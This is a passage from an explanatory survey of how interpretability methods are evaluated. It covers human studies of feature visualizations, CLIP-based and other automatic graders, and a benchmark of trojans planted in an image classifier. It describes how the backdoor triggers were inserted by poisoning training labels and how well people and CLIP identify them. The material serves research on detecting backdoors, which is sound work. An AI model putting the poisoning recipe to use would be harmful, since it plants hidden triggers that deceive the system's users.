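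All four kinds of reference image helped to a statistically significant degree, but none did significantly better than the others. If people struggled because incidental details in photographs distracted them from the important part, blurring those details should have helped, but blurred photographs did not do significantly better than unblurred ones.

The improvement over having no references is also small. Without references, people can do better than chance by assuming that the unit responds to the main object in the photograph. Three of the researchers labelled which square covered less of that object, and choosing that square gave 63% accuracy on average. Their majority answer gave 70%, slightly more than participants achieved with synthetic images, although it pools three people's judgements.

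Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Some of the difficulty probably comes from the task, because a square of fixed size can't neatly cover an eye or a stripe. Accuracy also tended to be lower when the two squares had similar effects on the unit.

Fel and colleagues adapted this test to find out whether MACO's images help people more than Fourier images do. They used the outputs for 19 ImageNet classes, such as peacock and broccoli, in three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Each participant saw either Fourier images, MACO images with or without the transparency map, or no images. The researchers analysed answers from 174 people, after excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance.

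In a pilot study, the harmless square often landed on the background, and people who saw no reference images were still right 83% of the time. So in the main experiment, Fel and colleagues put that square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

Compared with showing no images, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 with the transparency map and 2.5 without it (reported as increases of 0.69 and 0.92 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds). Someone who would be right 60% of the time unaided would then be right about 75% or 79% of the time. Both versions of MACO did significantly better than the Fourier method, which did not do significantly better than showing no images. The two versions did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the transparency map helps. People found the vision transformer hardest to predict.

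This is good evidence that MACO improved on the older method for class outputs. It doesn't show that MACO's images are as helpful as photographs, because the experiment had no natural examples. It also doesn't show what people learned from the images. Participants weren't told the class name, so an image could have helped merely by letting them recognise a peacock, which they would then know to keep visible. A group that saw only the word "peacock" might have done just as well.

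### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They studied six vision transformers: two trained to classify labelled images, two trained on images without labels (DINOv2 and DINOv3), and two trained on images paired with text (CLIP and SigLIP). The units were features that sparse autoencoders had found in each model's final representation. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

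For every feature, people saw one synthetic MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and a heatmap of each photograph showing where the feature was active. Because people saw all of these together, we can't tell which helped, and a viewer could often have done the task with the photographs and heatmaps alone.

In the first task, which tests what the researchers call localizability, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on how the activation at that pixel compares with the rest of the heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with an activation no higher than the clicked one, and m the same share for a pixel of average activation. The score is

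0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If m is 0.7, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 35th scores 0.25.

The name "chance-anchored" is a little misleading, because random clicks don't necessarily average 0.5. With m at 0.7, they average 0.25 on the 70% of pixels below the anchor and 0.75 on the other 30%, or 0.40 overall. The anchor does still make scores more comparable between concentrated and spread-out features.

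In the second task, people wrote a short description of the feature. Colin and colleagues first called the quality this tests nameability, and later semanticity. They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average similarity, measured with CLIP, between the description and the most active patch of each of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions and patches score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

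| Model | Localizability (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base size | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four general-purpose models scored lower than the supervised model of the same size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. This result fits the 2023 finding that newer and larger models aren't easier to understand, and extends it to features that are meant to be cleaner than individual neurons.

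Models with more concentrated features tended to score better, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between concentration and localizability. A natural explanation is that a small active area gives people something definite to point at. The scoring formula can't be the cause, because for any given percentile it gives a lower score when m is higher, and m tends to be higher for concentrated features.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to how well it performs on other tasks, but six models are too few to establish that. The rank correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which wasn't statistically significant but is compatible with a real trade-off.

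Neither score directly shows that a description is correct. People may agree on "bird" for a feature that responds only to feathers, and CLIP will probably score "bird" as a good match for patches of feathers. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP, as an outside model, has its own biases, but they use it because the vision models they studied offer no reliable way to check a written description against a feature.

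### Feeling that an image makes sense

Asking people for their impressions is quicker than testing their predictions, but the results can disagree. Borowski and colleagues showed participants synthetic and natural images for three channels and asked them to rate, on a slider from −100 to +100, how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as an explanation of the natural ones. Answers varied widely and averaged near zero, even though all three channels came from a set chosen for being easy to interpret. Yet the same people predicted activations well above chance with synthetic images. In interviews, some called the images exhausting to understand, and four said that their first gut feeling was the most reliable guide.

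People can also feel confident that they understand a feature and be wrong. In Colin and colleagues' study, DINOv2's features received the highest average confidence of any model's, but DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement.

### Natural examples as the baseline to beat

Borowski and colleagues argue that synthesis methods should improve on natural examples, which are simple to collect and already familiar to people. The Fourier method failed by that standard, since it was clearly less helpful than natural examples when people chose between photographs and only equally helpful when they judged the effect of covering part of one. These studies did not compare MACO with natural examples. People found VITAL's images easier to identify than MACO's, but identifying what an image shows is a different task from predicting how a unit will respond.

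Borowski and colleagues argue that natural images are the right test because the aim is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to know how a network handles ordinary photographs, though testing people on extreme photographs might seem unfair when some of them were shown other extreme photographs as references. The researchers also found that synthetic images activated channels about ten times as strongly as natural ones, well outside the range that people had to predict. Stopping the search early, when the activations matched, didn't solve the problem because the resulting images were faint and showed hardly anything meaningful.

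Fel and colleagues recommend synthetic images as a complement to other methods, but there is little evidence so far that combining them with natural images helps. In the 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found that a mixture of natural and synthetic images was no more helpful than either kind alone. However, the mixture replaced some natural images with synthetic ones instead of adding to them, and the test covered only 18 units.

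A better defence of synthesis is that natural examples can't show a feature that is missing from the collection, as the fork trojan illustrates. None of these experiments could have detected this advantage, because the test photographs came from the same sort of collection as the natural references. If the collection had no forks in it, the natural references for the cicada output of the classifier that mistakes forks for cicadas would all be cicadas, and people who saw them would easily choose a photograph of a cicada over one of a bus. A synthetic image that showed the tines of a fork would reveal much more about the classifier, but it could only make people worse at this test.

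Even a collection that includes forks might not reveal that forks activate the cicada output. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs include 50 of each class, so the nine that activate that output most could easily all be cicadas. An inspector would have to look further down the ranking or already suspect forks.

This defence shows a limit of photographs, but not that synthesis overcomes it. Even if a search produces a picture of a fork, the picture is useful only if people recognise the fork and realise that it matters. To test whether they do, researchers need a feature that they know and the viewers don't, and reference images made without access to any photograph of that feature.

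## How do CLIP and other models score reconstructions?

The 2023 human study by Zimmermann and colleagues covered only 767 units across nine networks and cost at least $12,000, according to *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). An automatic grader costs very little per picture, so researchers can apply it to every unit in a network or rerun it after each small change to a synthesis method. But its scores are easy to misread without knowing how it calculates them.

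### From similarity to confidence

In the trojan benchmark, Casper and colleagues gave CLIP the same eight-option questions as people. The program handles each picture in four steps:

1. CLIP's encoders turn the picture and each of the eight options into embeddings, their positions in CLIP's shared space.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and each option's embedding.
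3. It multiplies all eight similarities by the same constant.
4. It applies a function called softmax, which turns the results into eight positive numbers that add up to 1. These are CLIP's confidences.

If the similarities are s₁ to s₈ and the constant is c, the confidence in the first option is

e^(c·s₁) / (e^(c·s₁) + e^(c·s₂) + … + e^(c·s₈))

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to the right answer, "fork", and 0.25 to each of the seven wrong answers. The formula then simplifies to 1/(1 + 7e^(−0.03c)), where c is the constant. With a constant of 100, the confidence in "fork" is 74%. With a constant of 10, it is 16%, slightly more than the 12.5% expected from guessing. "Fork" ranks first in both cases.

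CLIP learns the constant during training. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100, because higher values made training unstable. Training tuned the constant for picking the right caption from a batch of 32,768, so there is no reason to expect it to give sensible confidences in an eight-option test.

Confidence and accuracy are different measures. If ten pictures all had the similarities in this example, CLIP would be right every time, but its average confidence could be 74% or 16%, depending on the constant. Now suppose the right answer has a similarity of 0.27, one wrong answer has 0.28 and the other six have 0.22. CLIP chooses the wrong answer, but with a constant of 100 its confidence in the right one is 27%, more than twice the chance level.

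Casper and colleagues scored people by the share who chose the right answer, and CLIP by its confidence in that answer. People did better, but the size of the difference depends partly on the constant. CLIP's accuracy would have been a fairer comparison, because the constant doesn't affect it.

For most methods, the researchers averaged CLIP's confidence in the right answer over ten pictures. If CLIP were 99% confident for three pictures that clearly showed a fork and 12.5% confident for seven meaningless ones, the average would be only 38%. A person could ignore the meaningless pictures and answer correctly. For the two methods that visualize neurons inside the network, each picture shows a different neuron, so the researchers used only the picture that CLIP classified most confidently. If CLIP is confidently wrong about that picture, the method scores close to zero, whatever the other nine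 show.

### Pictures, words and the list of options

For the patch and style trojans, the options were reference images, such as the strawberry, so CLIP compared one image with another. For natural triggers such as the fork, the options were written descriptions.

These two kinds of comparison produce similarities on different scales. In Colin and colleagues' study, people's descriptions scored 0.25 to 0.28 on average against image patches. Similarities between images can be much higher. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) reports a similarity of about 0.90 between a painting and a greyscale copy of it. Paintings shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels and enlarged again still had a similarity of around 0.6 to the originals. Two different pictures of strawberries would probably score lower than near-copies, but gaps of 0.1 between one reference image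 and another seem quite possible. If the right answer scores 0.1 higher than seven equally scored wrong ones, a constant of 100 gives it a confidence of 99.97%. CLIP's confidence for a strawberry therefore isn't directly comparable with its confidence for a fork.

Irrelevant properties such as background and colour also affect image-to-image matching. Text avoids this, but it can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and CLIP can't tell which is meant from the word "crane" alone. Putting each class name into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences added another 3.5. A synthetic patch isn't really a photo of anything, so it isn't obvious which wording would suit it.

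With the best wording, CLIP's first choice among ImageNet's 1,000 classes was correct for 76.2% of photographs, and the right class was among its first five choices for 95%. Choosing from eight options is much easier, but these figures are for photographs, and CLIP can still choose wrongly when it can't interpret a reconstruction.

The number of options also affects confidence. If the fork picture had 999 wrong answers with a similarity of 0.25 instead of seven, CLIP's confidence in "fork" would fall from 74% to 2%, although "fork" would still rank first. (In practice, most of the 999 would be much less similar to the picture.)

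The score also depends on the options, since CLIP has to choose one even if none fits. Radford and colleagues asked CLIP to classify photographs of faces, using a list that included crime-related and non-human categories alongside race and gender. CLIP assigned 35.0% of the photographs of children aged 3 to 9 to a crime-related or non-human category. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the figure fell to 4.3%. A reconstruction that resembles a rake could likewise score well as a "fork" if no other option has prongs, whether CLIP or a person is choosing.

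### Written words, arrangements and counts

Images on the internet often contain writing that repeats the caption, so CLIP learned to treat the written word "apple" as evidence of an apple. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) credits Goh and colleagues with first describing the problem. When an object had a handwritten label attached, CLIP classified the object as whatever the label said. The same article cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

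Researchers are still working on this. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the components of CLIP that are most sensitive to writing and suppresses them without retraining the network. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tests another method on photographs with neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other text added by an image-editing model.

A legible word in a reconstruction can make CLIP's score misleading. For example, an image generator asked for something near a fork might draw a restaurant sign with the word "FORK" on it. CLIP would probably choose the right answer, even if the sign had no effect on the classifier's cicada output. This problem mainly concerns methods that use a generator, because patches made by adjusting pixels rarely contain readable words.

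CLIP also has trouble with how things in an image relate to each other. Earlier research concluded that it treats images and text largely as unordered collections of concepts. In the extreme case, a text encoder that simply added up a vector for each word would give "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" the same embedding, so no image could match one better than the other. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) builds on this research and finds that the problem lies in matching images to text, and that CLIP does better within a single medium. Image-to-image grading may therefore suffer less.

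*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that better training can't fully solve the problem. It aims to prove that, even in a simplified world of objects, attributes and spatial arrangements, no way of placing images and texts in a space like CLIP's can represent all three correctly. The result would also apply to the real world, which contains the simplified one as a special case.

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was also poor at counting objects in computer-generated scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car. They note that people can count such objects without special training.

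This matters little when the options are "fork", "apple" and "sandwich", but it would matter for a unit that responds to two eyes but not one, or for a trojan that works only when a strawberry appears on a picture of a red wolf. CLIP might give a high score to any picture containing both a strawberry and a wolf, wherever they were.

### How CLIP places generated images

A synthetic patch looks unlike most of the images CLIP learned from. Radford and colleagues say they were naive to assume that a large and varied training set would leave few unfamiliar images, and they give MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as a counterexample. CLIP also did badly on satellite images and microscope images of lymph nodes. A patch full of repeated fragments and unnatural colours may be at least as unfamiliar as these.

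Asperti's study gives some evidence that CLIP represents AI-generated paintings differently from paintings by people. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to CLIP embeddings of both kinds of painting. The two kinds largely separated along the first two directions, although the analysis used no labels. Greyscale copies and copies reduced to 112 by 112 pixels also separated, so neither colour nor very fine detail can fully explain the difference.

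Asperti then adjusted individual AI paintings to move them along the first direction, changing each colour value by less than 5% of its full range. The results looked almost identical to the originals, but four examples moved by 0.21 to 0.47, enough to cross a good part of the plot. These movements may be unusually large, since the average for this kind of adjustment was only 0.079 in a later comparison in the same study. Still, the examples show that changes people barely notice can substantially alter an embedding.

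An artificial look affects some uses of CLIP more than others. If it lowers a picture's similarity to all eight options by 0.03, every confidence stays the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. It is a problem in the eight-option test only if it affects some options more than others, as it might if one reference image were a cartoon and the rest were photographs. It is a bigger problem when researchers compare the raw similarities of pictures made by different methods, because a method could score higher for making pictures that look more like photographs, even if they don't show the feature more clearly.

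The nearly invisible changes are most worrying if CLIP helps to make the pictures as well as grade them, because a search that adjusts pixels to raise a CLIP score could do so without making the picture easier for people to recognise. Most methods in the trojan benchmark search with the target model instead, so there is no obvious reason for hidden patterns to push CLIP towards the right answer, although they could still make its answers less reliable.

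Asperti studied only paintings and leaves open whether photographs behave the same way. The directions he found are specific to his collection, and the two groups were fairly close in CLIP's space before projection. The study doesn't measure how much an artificial look would affect a choice between a fork and an apple. It does support his warning about measures such as FID, which compare images using a trained network's features and may reflect differences people don't notice.

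### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated a different human test, in which a person chooses between two photographs. They kept the reference images and the two new photographs, called queries, but replaced the person with a program that measures how similar images look. The right answer is still the query that activates the target model's unit more.

Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query q and a set E of reference images. E⁺ contains the nine strongly activating references and E⁻ the nine weakly activating ones. For each query, the program computes

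Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

which is positive if the query looks more like the strongly activating images. If q⁺ is the query that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other one, the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α sets how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks for the same unit.

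Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.2, Δ(q⁻) is −0.1, and the difference is 0.3. The researchers presumably divided by α, which the paper gives as 0.16, so the probability here is 87%. Multiplying cosine similarities by 0.16 could never produce a score above about 0.65, and the paper reports scores of 0.99.

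The researchers used human results for 5% of the units to choose α so that the scores covered about the same range as people's accuracy. This puts the program's confidence on the same scale as the human scores, which largely avoids the problem with CLIP's constant.

The similarities come from DreamSim, a model that combines several vision networks, some trained the same way as CLIP. Its developers finetuned it to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

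The correlation between the machine and human scores was 0.98 for averages over whole networks and 0.80 for individual units. The 0.80 is close to the best possible result, because each unit's human score comes from only about 30 answers. If a unit's true accuracy is 80%, chance alone will typically move its score up or down by about 7 percentage points. The researchers simulated this noise and estimated that even an ideal measure would reach a correlation of only 0.82.

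Agreement on averages turned out to be a weak test. The researchers also tried LPIPS, an older similarity measure. Its correlation with people's judgments was again 0.98 for whole networks but only about 0.5 for individual units. Someone deciding whether to trust the picture of one unit needs the figure for individual units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had already tried LPIPS on the same human data and found that it agreed with people mainly in a network's early layers.

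In a further test, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel made predictions before collecting human answers. For InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the task to 236 people. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring units. The correlation between machine scores and human performance was 0.85 for the new units.

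The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. InceptionV1 had the highest average score, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. A ResNet-50's average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass over the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

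The network's average score was above chance even before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A high score therefore shows that a unit's images are easy to match, but not that the unit has learned anything useful. The score also shares the human test's weaknesses, including that it uses extreme photographs and can be answered by elimination.

Most of these results use natural examples as references. With synthetic references and no retuning, the correlation for whole networks was 0.95, but the researchers report no figure for individual units. LPIPS did well on whole networks and poorly on units, so the 0.95 correlation does not show that the score can replace people when judging a single synthesized image.

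*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they contain more than one. In user studies, the measures often outperformed the participants. This makes them useful for finding units that mix several features, but they can be a poor substitute for human graders, because a theme that only a program can find doesn't help a human inspector.

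### CoSy: turning a description back into images

CoSy, short for "concept synthesis", tests written descriptions by running feature synthesis in reverse. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, start from a phrase that someone has proposed for a unit and check whether pictures of it activate the unit:

1. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, draws pictures of the description. The researchers used 50 pictures per description in their tests.
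2. The target model processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the program records the unit's activation for each.
3. The program compares the two sets of activations.

It compares the generated pictures with control photographs in two ways. The first, AUC, pairs every generated picture with every control photograph and measures the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The second, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the average activation for the generated pictures minus the average for the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the controls' activations.

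For example, suppose four control photographs produce activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two generated pictures produce 3.5 and 5. The first generated picture scores higher than three controls and the second scores higher than all four, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The generated pictures average 4.25 and the controls average 2.5. The standard deviation of the controls is about 1.29, so the MAD is (4.25 − 2.5) / 1.29, or about 1.36.

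Kopf and colleagues checked the method on class outputs, where the right description is the name of the class. Across 50 classes in each of four networks, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. The networks also responded to generated pictures much as they did to photographs of the same class, though slightly more strongly. These are favourable conditions, because most ImageNet classes are objects that an image generator can draw well.

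*CoSy* then compared three methods for describing neurons in the second-to-last layer, where the correct descriptions are unknown. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT had an AUC of 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. CoSy may favour INVERT, which chooses its descriptions by maximizing AUC on labelled photographs. It may also favour *LINE* (2026), a newer method that generates images to develop its descriptions and uses CoSy as a benchmark.

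MILAN often gives descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to draw. Its low scores could therefore mean that the descriptions are wrong or that the generated images don't match them. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be easy to understand anyway. That is a fair criticism of "similar patterns", but "white areas" is easy to understand and could accurately describe a neuron. All the methods scored lower on earlier layers, where such simple features are common, and those scores could also reflect either bad descriptions or bad images.

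CoSy is better at catching descriptions that are too broad than ones that are too narrow. In the earlier example, a unit fires only for pets. The description "animal" would score lower than "pet" because many of the pictures generated from it would show wild animals, which don't activate the unit. But "dog" would score about as well as "pet", because every picture of a dog would activate the unit and few of the control photographs would.

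CoSy scores explanations with the target model rather than CLIP, so it could test a suspicion about the fork trojan without photographs of forks. The AUC might look low, though. If generated forks worked as rarely as fork photographs, 30.8% of them would activate the cicada output more than every control photograph did. If the rest had no effect, the AUC would be about 0.65. Kopf and colleagues describe MILAN's average, which was below 0.65, as close to random guessing. The MAD would show the effect more clearly. If the successful forks activated the output about 6.5 standard deviations above the controls, as correct class names did in a ResNet-18, the MAD would be about 2, compared with roughly zero for random names.

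## Which methods help people find a trojan, and does CLIP agree?

In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested nine methods on the trojan benchmark by asking people and CLIP the same questions about the same pictures. With the best method, people chose the right trigger 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. CLIP's confidence in the right trigger averaged about 13% across all nine methods.

### The twelve trojans

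A single ResNet-50 carried all the trojans. The researchers picked each target class at random, so a trigger is usually unrelated to the label it produces.

| Trigger | Type | Photographs affected | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
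| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar fur | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

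To plant a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a 64-by-64-pixel picture onto 1 in every 3,000 of the 224-by-224-pixel training images and gave those images the wrong label. They varied the patch's colours, added noise and blurred its edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to any square with a sharp border. For a style trojan, they redrew the same proportion of images. For natural trojans, they changed only the labels, on about twice as many images.

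The natural trojans were much less reliable than the others. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that all but one of them worked on at least half of the source images. The lower figures in the table come from the later version, which used photographs from outside the training set. The types probably differ in reliability because photographs of forks vary greatly, while copies of a patch are nearly identical.

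### The survey

For each trojan, the researchers made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that scored best on that method's own objective. They did not select pictures for their resemblance to the trigger, which would have made the test much too easy.

Casper and colleagues then recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. Everyone answered one question for each of the twelve trojans, plus one question with an obvious answer. The researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got the obvious question wrong.

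For each question, participants chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so they needed no knowledge of neural networks. The researchers selected the wrong options to be similar to the trigger in colour, meaning or both.

The table gives the percentage of people who chose the right trigger. The figures for each type are averages over its four trojans.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural | All twelve |
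|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, class output | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, class output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA (original) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
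| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

### Which pictures people recognised

The three methods that use the image generator BigGAN (both versions of RFLA, and SNAFUE) did far better than the others on natural triggers. BigGAN mostly generates objects, which helps a lot when the trigger is an object. The researchers deliberately chose triggers that the general public would recognise, so the benchmark favours methods that produce recognisable things. It did not test whether a method could faithfully reproduce a strange texture.

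Members of the team also developed those three methods, while the feature visualizations came from a standard software library. Tuning might have improved the visualizations, though TABOR did badly even after the researchers tuned it for their trojans.

Results vary greatly between individual trojans, which the averages don't show. For the fork, 98% of people chose correctly with the original RFLA, 90% with adversarial patches and 71% with SNAFUE, but only 1% with RFLA-Gen. For the strawberry, 69% chose correctly with RFLA-Gen and 10% with the original RFLA. These two methods use the same generator and nearly the same objective, so it would be very hard to predict which will work on a new trojan.

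The method of drawing the picture also made a large difference. The Fourier and CPPN pictures both maximize the same class output in the same network, but the CPPN pictures scored three times as high. For the smiley emoji, CPPN scored 97% and Fourier scored 12%. A CPPN tends to draw smooth curves, which may suit a simple cartoon face.

The CPPN results also show that maximizing a class output can reveal a trojan as well as the normal features of the class. In the CPPN pictures for the cicada output, 83% of people recognised a fork. Only 1% recognised the strawberry in the pictures for goose. This may be because the strawberry trojan works only on red wolves, though 73% recognised the green star, which works only on wallets.

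Pictures of inner neurons were less useful than pictures of the class output. With a CPPN, the inner neurons scored 24% and the class output 37%. With the Fourier method, both were at chance level. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through several neurons acting together, and that many of the neurons they pictured respond to irrelevant features. In some cases the software failed and returned a grey image.

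The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They ran ordinary photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time in the second-to-last layer, and kept the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target class most on average. Doubling an activation of zero has no effect. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.5 in every photograph. Another has an activation of 4 in the 1 photograph in 100 that contains a fork, and 0 in the rest. If both influence the cicada output equally, doubling adds an average of 0.5 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The procedure would choose the first neuron and miss the one that detects forks.

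Showing people the pictures from all nine methods at once raised the score to 49%, but the improvement over the original RFLA wasn't statistically significant. On each of the twelve trojans, at least one method did better alone than all nine did together, probably because the useless pictures distracted people from the useful ones. If an inspector could have picked the best method for each trojan, the average would have been 72%, although part of that comes from lucky scores on the style trojans.

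Casper and colleagues still recommend using several methods together, because nobody knows beforehand which will work. That seems right for an inspector who wants to avoid a disaster. With the combined pictures, 88% of people recognised the fork, but an inspector relying on RFLA-Gen alone would almost certainly have missed it.

The researchers also tested 16 saliency methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger. These methods highlight the parts of an existing photograph that most affected the output. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, beat it consistently.

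### Styles, and scores that come from noise

No method reliably helped people recognise the styles. Averaged over the nine methods, people recognised the right style 14% of the time, barely above chance, even though the style trojans worked on 82% to 100% of photographs. The small size of many pictures can't be the only problem, because the feature visualizations fill the whole image and did no better than the patches.

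TABOR scored highest on styles, at 27%, including 45% for jellybeans, even though its pictures look like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones, which is plausible for a picture of many small coloured sweets.

Multiple choice has this weakness more generally. If 100 people guess at random among eight options, usually between 6 and 19 of them will be right. Many of the scores fall well outside this range, in both directions. For example, RFLA-Gen scored 1% on the fork, and random guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 40,000 tries. People who see an unhelpful picture tend to agree on whichever option has similar colours or shapes instead of guessing at random, and that option may be right or wrong.

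The appropriate baseline is therefore the share of people who would choose the right option after seeing a picture with no information about the trojan. The researchers could have measured this with an eleventh group, shown noise or pictures made from a clean network. Without such a group, scores of 30% or 40% are hard to interpret. The 98% score for the fork is still convincing, especially because the wrong options were similar to the right one.

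The higher score for natural triggers could come partly from a difference in the answer options. Natural triggers had written options, and a word such as "sandwich" covers sandwiches of every kind. For a patch or a style, people had to match the pictures to one particular image.

### CLIP's answers

CLIP's average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% for the worst method to 21% for the best. Both are far below the best human score, and 6% is half of what CLIP would get by giving every option equal confidence.

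The next table compares the scores for each trigger. The human scores are the percentage of people who chose correctly, and the CLIP scores are CLIP's confidence in the right answer.

| Trigger | People, average of nine methods | People, best method | CLIP, average of nine methods | CLIP, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 39% | 97% | 5% | 15% |
| Clownfish | 47% | 93% | 39% | 90% |
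| Green star | 26% | 73% | 4% | 18% |
| Strawberry | 22% | 69% | 2% | 4% |
| Jaguar fur | 18% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Elephant skin | 14% | 43% | 8% | 22% |
| Jellybeans | 16% | 45% | 8% | 22% |
| Wood grain | 8% | 26% | 0% | 2% |
| Fork | 44% | 98% | 3% | 5% |
| Apple | 43% | 97% | 16% | 80% |
| Sandwich | 43% | 100% | 54% | 95% |
| Donut | 28% | 86% | 6% | 15% |

CLIP did well on the clownfish and the sandwich, and on the apple with one method. On the ten trojans other than the clownfish and the sandwich, its average confidence was about 7%, and people's average was 26%.

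People and CLIP disagree most clearly on the fork trojan. People's scores ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the method, but CLIP's confidence was between 0% and 5% for all nine methods. A researcher who used CLIP to choose a method would have concluded that all nine failed, even though one of them let almost everyone identify the fork.

Comparing people's accuracy with CLIP's confidence can be unfair to CLIP, but that doesn't explain the result for the fork. When CLIP ranks the right option first out of eight, its confidence in that option must be at least 12.5%. If its average confidence in "fork" over ten pictures is 5%, it can have ranked "fork" first for at most four of them, since five would bring the average above 6%. CLIP's accuracy would therefore be at most 40% for any method scored with this average. The two methods that visualize inner neurons are each scored on a single picture,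 so a confidence of 5% or less means that CLIP got that picture wrong.

CLIP can also overestimate how well people will recognize a trojan. Its confidence in the sandwich was above 30% for six of the nine methods, but only three methods led more than 30% of people to the right answer.

CLIP and people agreed only loosely on which triggers were easy. The rank correlation between their average scores for the twelve trojans is about 0.37, which could easily arise by chance with so few trojans. Casper and colleagues conclude that human trials are the best standard until automated graders improve. But they tested only CLIP, a model from 2021, so their result doesn't show how well a current model that can examine and discuss images would do.

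### The 2024 competition

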